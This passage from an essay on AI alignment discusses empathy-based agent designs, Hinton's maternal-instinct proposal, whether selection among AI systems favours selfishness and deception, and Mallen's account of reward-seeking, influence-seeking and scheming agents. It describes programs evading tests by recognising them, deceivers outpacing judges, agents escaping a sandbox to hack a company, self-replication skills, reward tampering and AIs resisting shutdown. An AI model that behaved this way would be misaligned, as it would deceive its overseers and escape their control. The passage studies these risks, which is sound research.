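with the weight w set at 0.5. Yoshida and Man call seeing the partner's state cognitive empathy and sharing its drive affective empathy.

| Sees partner's need | Shares partner's drive | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
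| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when its partner was low |

In this simulation, an agent that only observed its partner's need did nothing about it, and the pair soon failed. Knowing what someone needs is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them, and here that knowledge had no effect on the agent's reward.

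Sharing the drive changed the possessor's behaviour because feeding a hungry partner then reduced the possessor's own drive. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. With a weight w of 0.5 on the partner's drive, feeding a hungry partner reduces the possessor's drive by about 0.5 × 2.95 = 1.47. Passing the food instead of eating it leaves the possessor with a 10% risk of low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If we look only one step ahead, a possessor with high energy therefore gains by feeding a hungry partner whenever w is above 0.1. The weight works like relatedness in Hamilton's rule, or like the genetic similarity in the rewards that Rosseau and colleagues designed.

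The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and on an open field where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. The field is a small test of the idea that vulnerability leads to care, because each agent could one day need the other. Without a shared drive, they still didn't learn to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that these agents didn't look far enough ahead. Each had only a 0.05% chance of an accident per step, and their discount factor of 0.99 made a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1% of an immediate one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out care based on mutual need, but a designer can't rely on mutual need to make short-sighted agents help one another.

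In these tests the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact state. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added tests in which the possessor had to infer that state. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers calculated from its energy by a fixed formula. The possessor learned to read expressions by comparing its own expression with its own energy, then used this to read its partner's. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor only observed its partner's expression or energy estimate. They lasted about 2,150 when it shared the drive it inferred, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both. Yoshida and Man had not expected that pairs with a shared drive would last well over 1,000 steps even when the possessor had never learned to read expressions, but they did.

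This way of reading others worked because both agents used the same formula. A robot doesn't share our faces or our bodies, and people often smile out of politeness. If a robot's reward depended on how content someone looked, it could earn that reward by getting them to look content even if they weren't.

A shared drive could also reward a robot when a person dies. Suppose the robot's own drive is 0, a sick person's drive is 4, and w is 0.5, so the robot's total drive is 2. If the person dies and the program removes their term from the sum, the total falls to 0 and the robot receives a reward. The experiments avoided this problem because the episode ended when either agent failed. A designer who anticipated the problem could fix it by keeping a dead person's drive at its maximum.

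People also sometimes choose to be far from their set values. A marathon runner is hot, thirsty and exhausted, and someone who is fasting is hungry. A robot that shared their drives would want to stop the runner and feed the person fasting. To respect their choices, it would need to care about what they want as well as the state of their bodies.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", which goes further than giving it a shared need such as hunger. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI would soon seek to survive and to gain more control. He doesn't think people can stay safe by dominating systems more intelligent than themselves. He proposes maternal instincts because a baby and its mother are the only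 case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Hinton has repeated the proposal since. In Toronto in 2026, he said that AIs should "care more about us than they do about themselves" and that only such AIs would protect us from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He called this "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he compared AI with a mother again at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, and adds that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

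Hinton also addresses the worry that a superintelligence would rewrite itself. He expects most caring AIs to keep their maternal instinct because they won't want us to die. By the same reasoning, an AGI that wants paperclips would not change itself to want thumbtacks instead. This is plausible, but a flawed kind of care would persist for the same reason. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive would have no reason to start caring about their freedom.

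According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can only simulate care, and simulated care doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that the proposal is implausible but treats the missing biochemistry as only part of the problem. It argues that real care involves mutual feelings and isn't strategic, whereas simulated emotions often are.

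A machine's lack of hormones matters less if we want it to protect people and don't mind whether it feels anything. Yoshida and Man's agents had no hormones, yet they fed their partners once a shared drive made it worthwhile. The worry that a machine's care might be strategic is harder to answer. An AI might look after people because their welfare is one of its terminal goals, or because looking after them is currently the best way to avoid being replaced. An AI with either motive would behave well in ordinary tests, but only one with the first could be trusted once it no longer needed our approval. The first motive may not require hormones, but Hinton hasn't explained how to train it into a machine.

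### How genes shaped brains

Genes are another example of something simple that has long steered something much cleverer. They can't see a predator or plan an escape, but the brains they help build mostly behave in ways that spread them. Engineers might learn from how evolution produced this result.

Evolution gave animals many separate drives. An animal with a single drive to maximise fitness would have had trouble learning from so few offspring. Rivals could also have manipulated that drive, and the animal could have found ways to satisfy it without reproducing. When separate drives conflict, as when a hungry gazelle sees a lion, the stronger one wins. This suggests that engineers should treat alignment as several problems. Resisting hackers, sharing electricity fairly and looking after a child may each need their own solution, and a general instruction to be motherly might not provide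 any of them.

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how such drives could evolve. Each creature inherited a fixed network that rated what it saw as good or bad, and during its life the creature learned to get more of what the network rated as good. In early generations these ratings were poor, so learning made the creatures better at harmful things, such as running towards predators. Over many generations, selection eliminated the creatures with poor ratings, and learning became useful.

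Evolution's method is hard to copy because it depends on failure. Today's animals descend from those whose drives happened to work, and countless others died with drives that didn't. We can't safely allow many failures with a superintelligence. But we can't infer from the number of failures how hard the problem would be for an engineer, since evolution solves even easy problems by trial and error.

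### How far does the comparison with parents hold?

The care that evolution produced is much narrower than the care Hinton wants. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and usually drives other lambs away. Parents in many species, including humans, sometimes abandon young that would be too great a burden. Some writers doubt that human mothers have a single built-in urge to care for their young. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether the maternal instinct exists.

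Relatedness explains much of this selectiveness, and it also makes a mother's interests differ from those of her young. Suppose a bird has one worm and two chicks that are full siblings. The worm would add 3 units to the first chick's expected reproductive success or 4 to the second's. The mother is equally related to both, so selection favours giving the worm to the second. The first chick is fully related to itself but only half related to its sibling, so the worm is worth 3 to it if it eats the worm and 0.5 × 4 = 2 if its sibling does. Selection therefore favours begging for the worm. Biologists call this parent–offspring conflict. Chicks evolve to beg harder than their hunger justifies, and parents evolve to resist, so the young influence their parents but don't control them.

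A defender of Hinton's proposal could reply that a motive can persist outside the conditions that produced it. People adopt children and love them as their own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also suggests looking to caregivers for help with alignment, and her examples include babysitters and preschool teachers as well as parents and grandparents. Engineers could try to copy the care without its dependence on relatedness.

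But a looser motive depends more on cues, which others can exploit. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because a gaping mouth and a loud call are enough to make them bring food. An AI that responded to signs of human distress could likewise end up serving whoever displayed them most convincingly.

The designer would also have to decide how much the AI should care about each person. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine, which would reduce its owner's drive by 2 or a stranger's by 10. If the robot gives its owner a weight of 1 and the stranger a weight of 0.1, it will treat the owner, because the weighted reduction is 2 for the owner and only 1 for the stranger. We might forgive a mother who made this choice for her child, but not an ambulance service. With equal weights the stranger gets the medicine, but then the AI no longer gives anyone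 the special care a parent gives a child, and it may sacrifice one person whenever that helps others enough.

Good parents also overrule their children by insisting on vaccinations and bedtimes and taking dangerous things away. Children put up with this partly because they grow up, but in Hinton's comparison people stay babies forever. According to one of his slides in Toronto, the AI should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", and the AI would presumably be the judge of that potential. It might decide that we were safer without cars, or without the power to switch it off, much as a mother would resist being taken away from a child she thought couldn't cope alone.

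Evolution also maintains parental care in a way that wouldn't work for an AI. If a mutation makes a bird neglect its chicks, fewer of them survive to pass the mutation on. But an AI that neglected people would be copied just as often unless people noticed and stopped copying it.

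## Does selection among AI systems favour selfishness and deception?

People can stop copying an AI that neglects them, but only if they notice the neglect and still control the copying. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to weaken both safeguards, so that the AIs that spread furthest will be selfish.

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition erodes safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This spreads genes for killing cubs, even though the lions don't intend to spread them.

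Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly. Tractors also took over people's jobs and would count as selfish by that standard, so any danger has to come from the particular traits that competition favours.

He easily shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different AIs rather than one, because users want different things and a varied group of systems makes better decisions. Heredity holds even when companies train new models from scratch, because companies reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. Selection could also be fast, since millions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime.

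Being useful will help an AI spread, but so will merely appearing useful. When people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, they also reward it for repeating their mistaken beliefs. An AI that a company has built into its daily operations is hard to switch off, so it will probably outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

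Weak enforcement can also favour AIs that break rules. Hendrycks imagines that careful companies will tell their AIs never to break the law, while others will tell them not to get caught. Suppose one delivery robot never blocks fire exits and earns its owner £100 a day. Another blocks them whenever that saves time, and earns £105. If inspectors catch it on 2% of days and fine the owner £200 each time, the fines cost £4 a day on average, which leaves £101. Owners who compare the figures will buy the second robot. But if inspectors catch it on 5% of days, the fines average £10 a day, which leaves £95, and the law-abiding robot spreads instead.

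Hendrycks thinks the pressure for performance has so far outweighed the pressure for safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its makers could see much less clearly how it chose its moves. Language models then acquired abilities that nobody had planned. He expects companies to check an AI's decisions carefully at first. After months without a mistake, they would drop the checks to save money.

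One of his own examples is evidence against this. Web browsers meet all three conditions for selection: they vary, each version builds on the last, and some spread further than others. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a large advantage because some websites required it, yet it lost to Google's Chrome after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Competition in this case favoured security. The three conditions therefore let us predict that selection will happen, but whether it favours selfish AIs depends on what makes an AI spread.

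### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only a minimum and that a process that meets them can still differ greatly from the evolution of wolves. They describe the differences using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each evolving population has a position and each axis measures one way it can resemble the standard biological case.

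The first four dimensions below come from Godfrey-Smith's examples. Boudry and Friederich discuss the other three when they turn to technology.

| Dimension | Standard case in biology | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variants may come from deliberate changes |
| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, start the next generation | Developers can pass on what any running copy has learned |
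| Smoothness | Small genetic changes usually have small effects on fitness | Small changes to a network's weights often matter little, but one wrong line of code can stop it working |
| Reason for success | Mostly the organism's own features | Also its owner's advertising, prices and existing customers |
| Line of descent | From parents to offspring | Companies also take features from their rivals |
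| Size of steps | Mostly small | Designers can replace large parts at once |
| Foresight | None | Designers predict the effects of a change and choose what to keep |

Many cases in biology and culture differ greatly from standard natural selection. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

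The last dimension matters most to the argument. People can use foresight both in choosing which changes to try and in choosing which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second choice more important. Even if every change to a robot were random, a company would still end up with gentle robots by keeping only the gentle ones.

They therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, but his predictions about selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between selection with and without a chooser has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree, but think it is crucial for predicting what the AIs will be like.

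### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think that domestic animals are a better comparison for AI systems than wild ones. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. People killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, but the result was close to the opposite of selfishness.

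AI systems are still domesticated in this sense. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing efficiently. The comparison with domestication shifts the question to what the breeders want and how well they can get it.

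Competition might still push breeders towards results that none of them wants. The two philosophers reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and face lawsuits. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the company's security failures led to expensive settlements that helped to bankrupt it.

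Air crashes are public, though, so passengers know which airline to avoid. The example is less reassuring about faults that buyers never discover. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to anticipate everything that could go wrong. They also acknowledge that engineers understand AI's inner workings much less well. They answer that farmers bred plants successfully for millennia without knowing about DNA. But they also mention that some of those experiments went badly, and that new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous.

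An intelligent AI might also understand what the breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it was already selfish, so the objection is circular. They add that natural selection could explain the deception only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that.

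### Digital organisms that passed a test by playing dead

Selection can produce deceptive behaviour in things that have no motives, so the charge of circularity doesn't settle the question. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. An organism could earn extra processing time by performing certain tasks, and so copy itself faster. To study how the organisms coped with frequent mutations without this complication, Ofria tried to prevent them from getting faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

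The organisms got faster anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed dead in the test but copied themselves at full speed in the main population, where the inputs were different.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to use random numbers to determine whether they performed the tasks that sped them up. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

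None of these programs could have known it was being tested. A mutation happened to stop some of them from copying themselves under test conditions, and the test deleted competitors that behaved the same way in the test as outside it. Ofria hadn't fully domesticated the organisms, because they made their own copies and he chose only which ones to delete. But a developer that discards every model that fails a safety test is applying the same kind of filter. Ofria caught the problem because he could also see how the organisms behaved outside the test, and a developer would need to see how its models behave outside the test too.

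### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They discuss what they call evolvable AI, systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

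Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives the programs a goal, and they have evolved into parasites and parasites of parasites. The three scientists think that evolvability may be a more important milestone than human-level intelligence. An evolving AI might be dangerous without being intelligent, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria are.

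AI could also inherit acquired traits, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in its account of the paper. A weightlifter's children aren't born with her muscles, but if one delivery robot learns a short cut, the company can install it in every later model. An AI could even improve its successors by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation. This would make its evolution much faster and more directed, so the outcome would depend heavily on the designer.

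The three recommend that people keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They argue that partial control breeds resistance, as partial treatment with antibiotics does. Suppose a million unwanted copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them can hide from the software that searches for them. Each sweep deletes 99% of the others. If no copies reproduce in the meantime, about 10,000 of the others remain after one sweep, 100 after two and one after three. By then, nearly all the surviving copies can hide.

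They also think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait affects how easily people can control them. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let us control other species.

Boudry answered with the example of chess programs in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. People have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. The example shows that ability needn't bring a desire to escape, but a chess program can act only on the board. An AI that manages a company's computers can affect the people who are supposed to control it, so if it did acquire such a desire, its ability would make matters worse.

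The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think selection among these models resembles ecology more than farming, because no one is in charge and hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs. He thinks variety among the breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way.

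Breeders choose some traits, but others could help an AI to spread regardless of what its breeder wants. One owner may keep an AI for writing contracts and another for designing games, but both will be slow to replace an AI that is difficult to remove. Such a trait could become common across many lines of AI without anyone asking for it.

Boudry says that if criminals selected AIs for their ability to get past security filters, this would be domestication by people with bad intentions, like the tobacco industry's work on addictive cigarettes. That classification is correct, but it doesn't make the AIs safer, because systems bred to escape detection would also be well prepared to survive if their owners lost control of them.

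The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how small the difference between the two scenarios can be. It picks a program from an archive of programs that write code, uses a language model to produce an altered version and tests the result. The programs also get better at improving themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine which programs have offspring. He seems right about this system, although its breeders no longer make the individual changes or judge each result themselves.

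### Can a language model deceive in the Darwinian sense?

The exchange continued in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed in *Reply to Boudry* to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that caution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because they feared it caused blood clots, although the disease caused far more. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree about the most dangerous case.

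They disagree more sharply about deception. The three scientists say that it already emerges from training. Boudry thinks that language models only produce the appearance of deception, because they continue stories as people would. He compares this with a model that declares its undying love in a romance. In biology, he says, a deceiver must have something to gain. The genes of a moth with false eyes on its wings spread when the pattern fools a bird, even though the moth doesn't intend anything. He claims that a language model in use has nothing to gain in this way, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

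This last claim is doubtful. If developers keep whichever of two versions of a model people rate higher, a version can spread by making weak answers look strong. It needn't intend to mislead people, any more than the moth does. Boudry could reply that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, but this applies only to the deception they find.

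### A model of AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI programs that design their own descendants. People act as breeders by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but they have no control over what the programs design.

The model begins with one program. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and no design ever appears twice, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree. A program's fitness, f, is the computing power that people allot to its descendants. If y(m) is the amount of program m in the present generation, and Q(n, m) is the probability that m designs n, then the amount of n in the next generation is

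Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m).

Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, the whole population gets steadily worse, because there are no better programs to select. A program that does well at first can also lose out later. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has doubled and B's has grown about 38-fold. A line's long-run growth rate per generation, which Harris calls its lineage exponent, matters more than the fitness of its founding program.

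To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed, nonzero probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. Good designs therefore can't disappear just because their successors are worse.

If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, Harris proves that nearly the whole population ends up close to that limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. We can divide the population into locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 and everything else:

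1. A locked copy with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 in each generation, and all its descendants stay in the first group.
2. Programs in the second group with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
3. An unlocked program may have a fitness above 1.9, but at least 10% of its successors are locked copies that join the first group. It therefore adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times its own amount to the second group.

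The second group can't grow by more than a factor of 1.9 per generation. The locked copies grow by a factor of 1.95, so the ratio of locked copies to the second group rises by about 2.6% per generation, or roughly 13-fold over 100 generations, and their share approaches 100%. The same reasoning applies to a dividing line at 1.99 or any other value below 2.

Both assumptions are necessary. Without locking, average fitness can go up and down forever. Without an upper limit, a new program may be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber the older locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. Harris also warns that a high average doesn't rule out disaster if a single bad program can cause one.

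The locking condition is stricter than anything developers do now. They can store old versions and run them again, but they also retire systems that still work well. In the model, programs don't communicate, combine their code or change their plans in response to what people do, and the people never change their criteria. This makes the model more useful for showing where a fixed criterion leads than for predicting what real companies will do.

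### A judge who rewards usefulness and deception

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its genuine capability and one from its success in deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a program can have any amount of either, and the fittest possible program has the most of both. Locking drives the population towards the highest fitness, so the population ends up with as much deception as programs can reach.

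An example with numbers shows how this might look to the people in charge. A judge scores four designs and gives each one computing power in proportion to its score. Useful designs earn 6 points for their work and less useful ones earn 4. Deceptive designs get another 3 points by making their work look better than it is. Each design copies itself exactly, and all four start with 25% of the population:

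| Design | Score | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and honest | 6 | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| Useful and deceptive | 9 | 35% | 70% | 91% |
| Less useful and honest | 4 | 15% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Less useful and deceptive | 7 | 27% | 20% | 7% |

The average usefulness of the population rises from 5 to about 5.9, but the share of deceptive programs rises from half to 98%. The less useful deceptive programs now also outnumber the more useful honest ones.

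Boudry's breeders would look for deception and punish it. Suppose the judge gives a score of zero to any deceptive program it catches. Useful deceivers score 9 when they aren't caught, and useful honest programs score 6, so the deceivers do worse on average if the judge catches them more than a third of the time. If the judge catches half of them, their average score falls to 4.5.

Domestication works in that case, but some deceivers may be harder to catch than others. If the judge catches a particular kind only 10% of the time, that kind averages 8.1 points and takes over, even though the judge has punished deception consistently. Like bacteria that resist an antibiotic, the programs that survive are the ones the judge rarely catches. To stay ahead, the judge would have to get better at catching deception as fast as the programs get better at hiding it, and Harris's fixed criterion rules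 that out.

Harris tentatively suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as a program's performance on a well-defined computing task. In the example, this would remove the 3 points for deception. Useful programs would then replace the others, but honest and deceptive ones would do equally well, so half the population would still be deceptive after ten generations.

Programs can also exploit objective tests, as Harris acknowledges. Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently during a test of their copying speed, even though no human judged it. Automatic scoring removes the advantage of flattering a judge, but programs may still benefit from recognising when they are being tested.

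### How close are AIs to reproducing without us?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. Boudry has since written that he finds it plausible that this will happen at some point, by accident or because someone does it on purpose.

Harris notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors. This alone doesn't make them feral, because people still allocate the computing power and decide which models to release. Feral AIs would have to obtain computers, install working copies of themselves and keep those copies running while people tried to delete them. The copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

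In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested these skills separately in *RepliBench*, a set of tasks in 20 groups. The best model they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers online and write programs that spread by themselves, but had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Developers have since released much more capable models, so those weaknesses are poor evidence about what AIs can't do now.

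In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents' actions. It doesn't prove that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed, as a reader commenting on Boudry's latest essay claimed. People had started those agents, and for blind selection to take over, the agents would have had to leave varied copies that kept competing with one another over many generations.

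Even then, Boudry doesn't expect a catastrophe. Hackers have released computer viruses for decades, including some that change their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to prevent a disaster. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one exception, the large animals our ancestors hunted to extinction, and attributes it to humans being far more intelligent than their prey. This exception is a problem for his argument, because people fear a similar gap in intelligence between AI and humans. He answers that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs working for us. This would help as long as our AIs were about as capable as the feral ones and we had bred them to be honest.

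It would also help to know when a system was close to being able to evolve by itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model's own abilities. At the delivery company, an assessor might check whether the robots can order new robots without a manager's approval, whether the new ones inherit changes that the old ones made to their software, and whether anyone can still stop production. The company would have to repeat the assessment after each major update, because the same model could become much more evolvable if someone gave it a purchasing account.

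## Does reinforcement learning produce AIs that seek their own selection?

Selection also happens inside a single AI system during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens the ways of thinking that lead to high-scoring actions. If an AI does better when it asks itself what the tests will check, it will learn to ask this more often, and it may end up caring about the score itself. In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), Alex Mallen argues that wanting reward is only one of several motives that can arise this way, and that some of the others are harder to notice.

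### How training selects motives

Mallen starts from the behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI's motives from how training selects them. The model treats the AI's mind as a collection of "cognitive patterns", such as habits, desires and rules of thumb. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* examines which patterns lead to the actions in training that most increase those patterns' own influence over the AI's behaviour after release. A pattern's fitness is how much of this influence it ends up with.

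Suppose the delivery company uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software. The developer trained it on programming tasks, and a chain of causes links each edit it made in training to its later influence:

1. The agent edits a program.
2. The program passes its tests.
3. The grader, an automated process that scores the work, gives a reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that produced the edit.
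5. The developer likes the trained agent and releases it.
6. The patterns that training strengthened determine what the agent does at the delivery company.
7. The agent's work has further effects, for example on who controls the company's money and computers.

Agents can do well in this process while wanting things at different points in it. A fitness-seeker wants the influence in step 6, or a close cause of it, such as the reward in step 3. A schemer wants something that comes after step 6, such as long-term power to fill the world with paperclips, and tries to get selected only as a means to that. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, mostly about steps 1 and 2. For example, an agent might like short functions, want tests to pass and enjoy agreeing with users. With these motives together, it can earn a lot of reward without wanting reward itself, much as hunger and lust together served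 human fitness.

An agent that only wants to write good software may score lower than all of these if the tests sometimes reward bad software. Developers can reduce this disadvantage with inoculation prompting, which means telling the agent during training that it may exploit faulty tests. An obedient agent can then score about as well as one that wants the reward.

Mallen gives two reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously. First, a desire for reward applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it, whereas a liking for short functions matters only in some tasks. Second, a schemer's goal also applies to every task, but a schemer needs the extra step of reasoning that seeking selection serves its long-term goal. Training never rewards that step separately, so it might disappear and leave an agent that seeks selection for its own sake.

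### Reward, return and influence

The most familiar fitness-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, where an episode is the set of actions that share one reward. It would use a bug to overwrite the number used in training, even if its program failed the tests and the recorded score was low. How dangerous it is depends partly on what it counts as an episode. An agent that expects its reward after fixing one bug has little time to seize control of anything, while one that treats a year's work at a delivery company as a single episode has much more.

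An agent might instead want a high return on its present action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its return. Suppose an episode has three actions, a single reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. The actions' returns are 8.1, 9 and 10. All three are proportional to the final reward, so an agent that seeks return behaves just like one that seeks reward.

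The two motives lead to different behavior if each action also gets its own score. Suppose an overseer scores its approval of each action separately, and the agent can write a note that lowers the score of its present action by 1 point but raises the score of the next by 4. The agent will write the note if it cares about the total, but not if it cares only about the present action. Mallen thinks the narrower motive might be safer, because an AI could hardly take over the world in one action. But he suspects that separate actions would sometimes cooperate. If some of them gained control of the reward system, they could reward the earlier actions that had helped them while giving up almost nothing.

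An influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to go on shaping what the AI does, and will give up reward for this. One kind, the deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the one doing the work after release. Quirks of training can favour influence-seeking over reward-seeking. Many methods limit how much a single training step can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, while another always scores 8. The risky plan has the higher average, 10 against 8. But if the limit makes a score of 100 count no more than a score of 8, training strengthens the safe plan more. An influence-seeker would therefore choose the safe plan, while an agent that wanted the highest average reward would choose the risky one. Mallen finds it just as plausible that such a limit would produce an agent that still wants reward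 but cares less about very large amounts of it.

### Same behaviour in training, different behaviour afterwards

Suppose a training task is to write code that calculates a robot's stopping distance, and one test wrongly expects 4 metres instead of 5. If they have adapted well to training, a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer will all add a line that returns 4 for that test, because that earns full marks. The developer can't tell them apart by looking at the code.

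The delivery company later asks the released agent to update its robots' braking software. The agent could discover that the robots will skid on wet roads. No test covers this fault, and people will probably notice it in a few months. The developer also runs what Mallen calls an honest test. It gives the agent full control over its own weights and training in an isolated container, truthfully tells it this, and watches what it does.

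| Motive | Skidding fault | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Makes the existing tests pass and may never look into wet roads | Probably follows its usual habits |
| Reward in this episode | Reports the fault only if it expects the grader to reward that | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Return on this action | The same, unless reporting costs the present action something | Sets the return on its present action to the maximum |
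| Influence after release | Fixes the fault, so that the company doesn't replace it later | Behaves well, so that the developer releases it |
| Long-term power | Does whatever gains it more trust or power | Behaves well, for the same reason |

These are pure cases, and Mallen expects real AIs to have mixed motives. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do when nobody is rewarding it. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it is. Otherwise its other motives would matter more, and those could be good or bad.

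The honest test works only if the agent believes what the developer says. A reward-seeker might suspect that the developer will step in as soon as it touches the reward and train it to behave differently. Developers could build a reputation for telling AIs the truth, but they might still fail to persuade a reward-seeker.

### Are fitness-seekers less dangerous than schemers?

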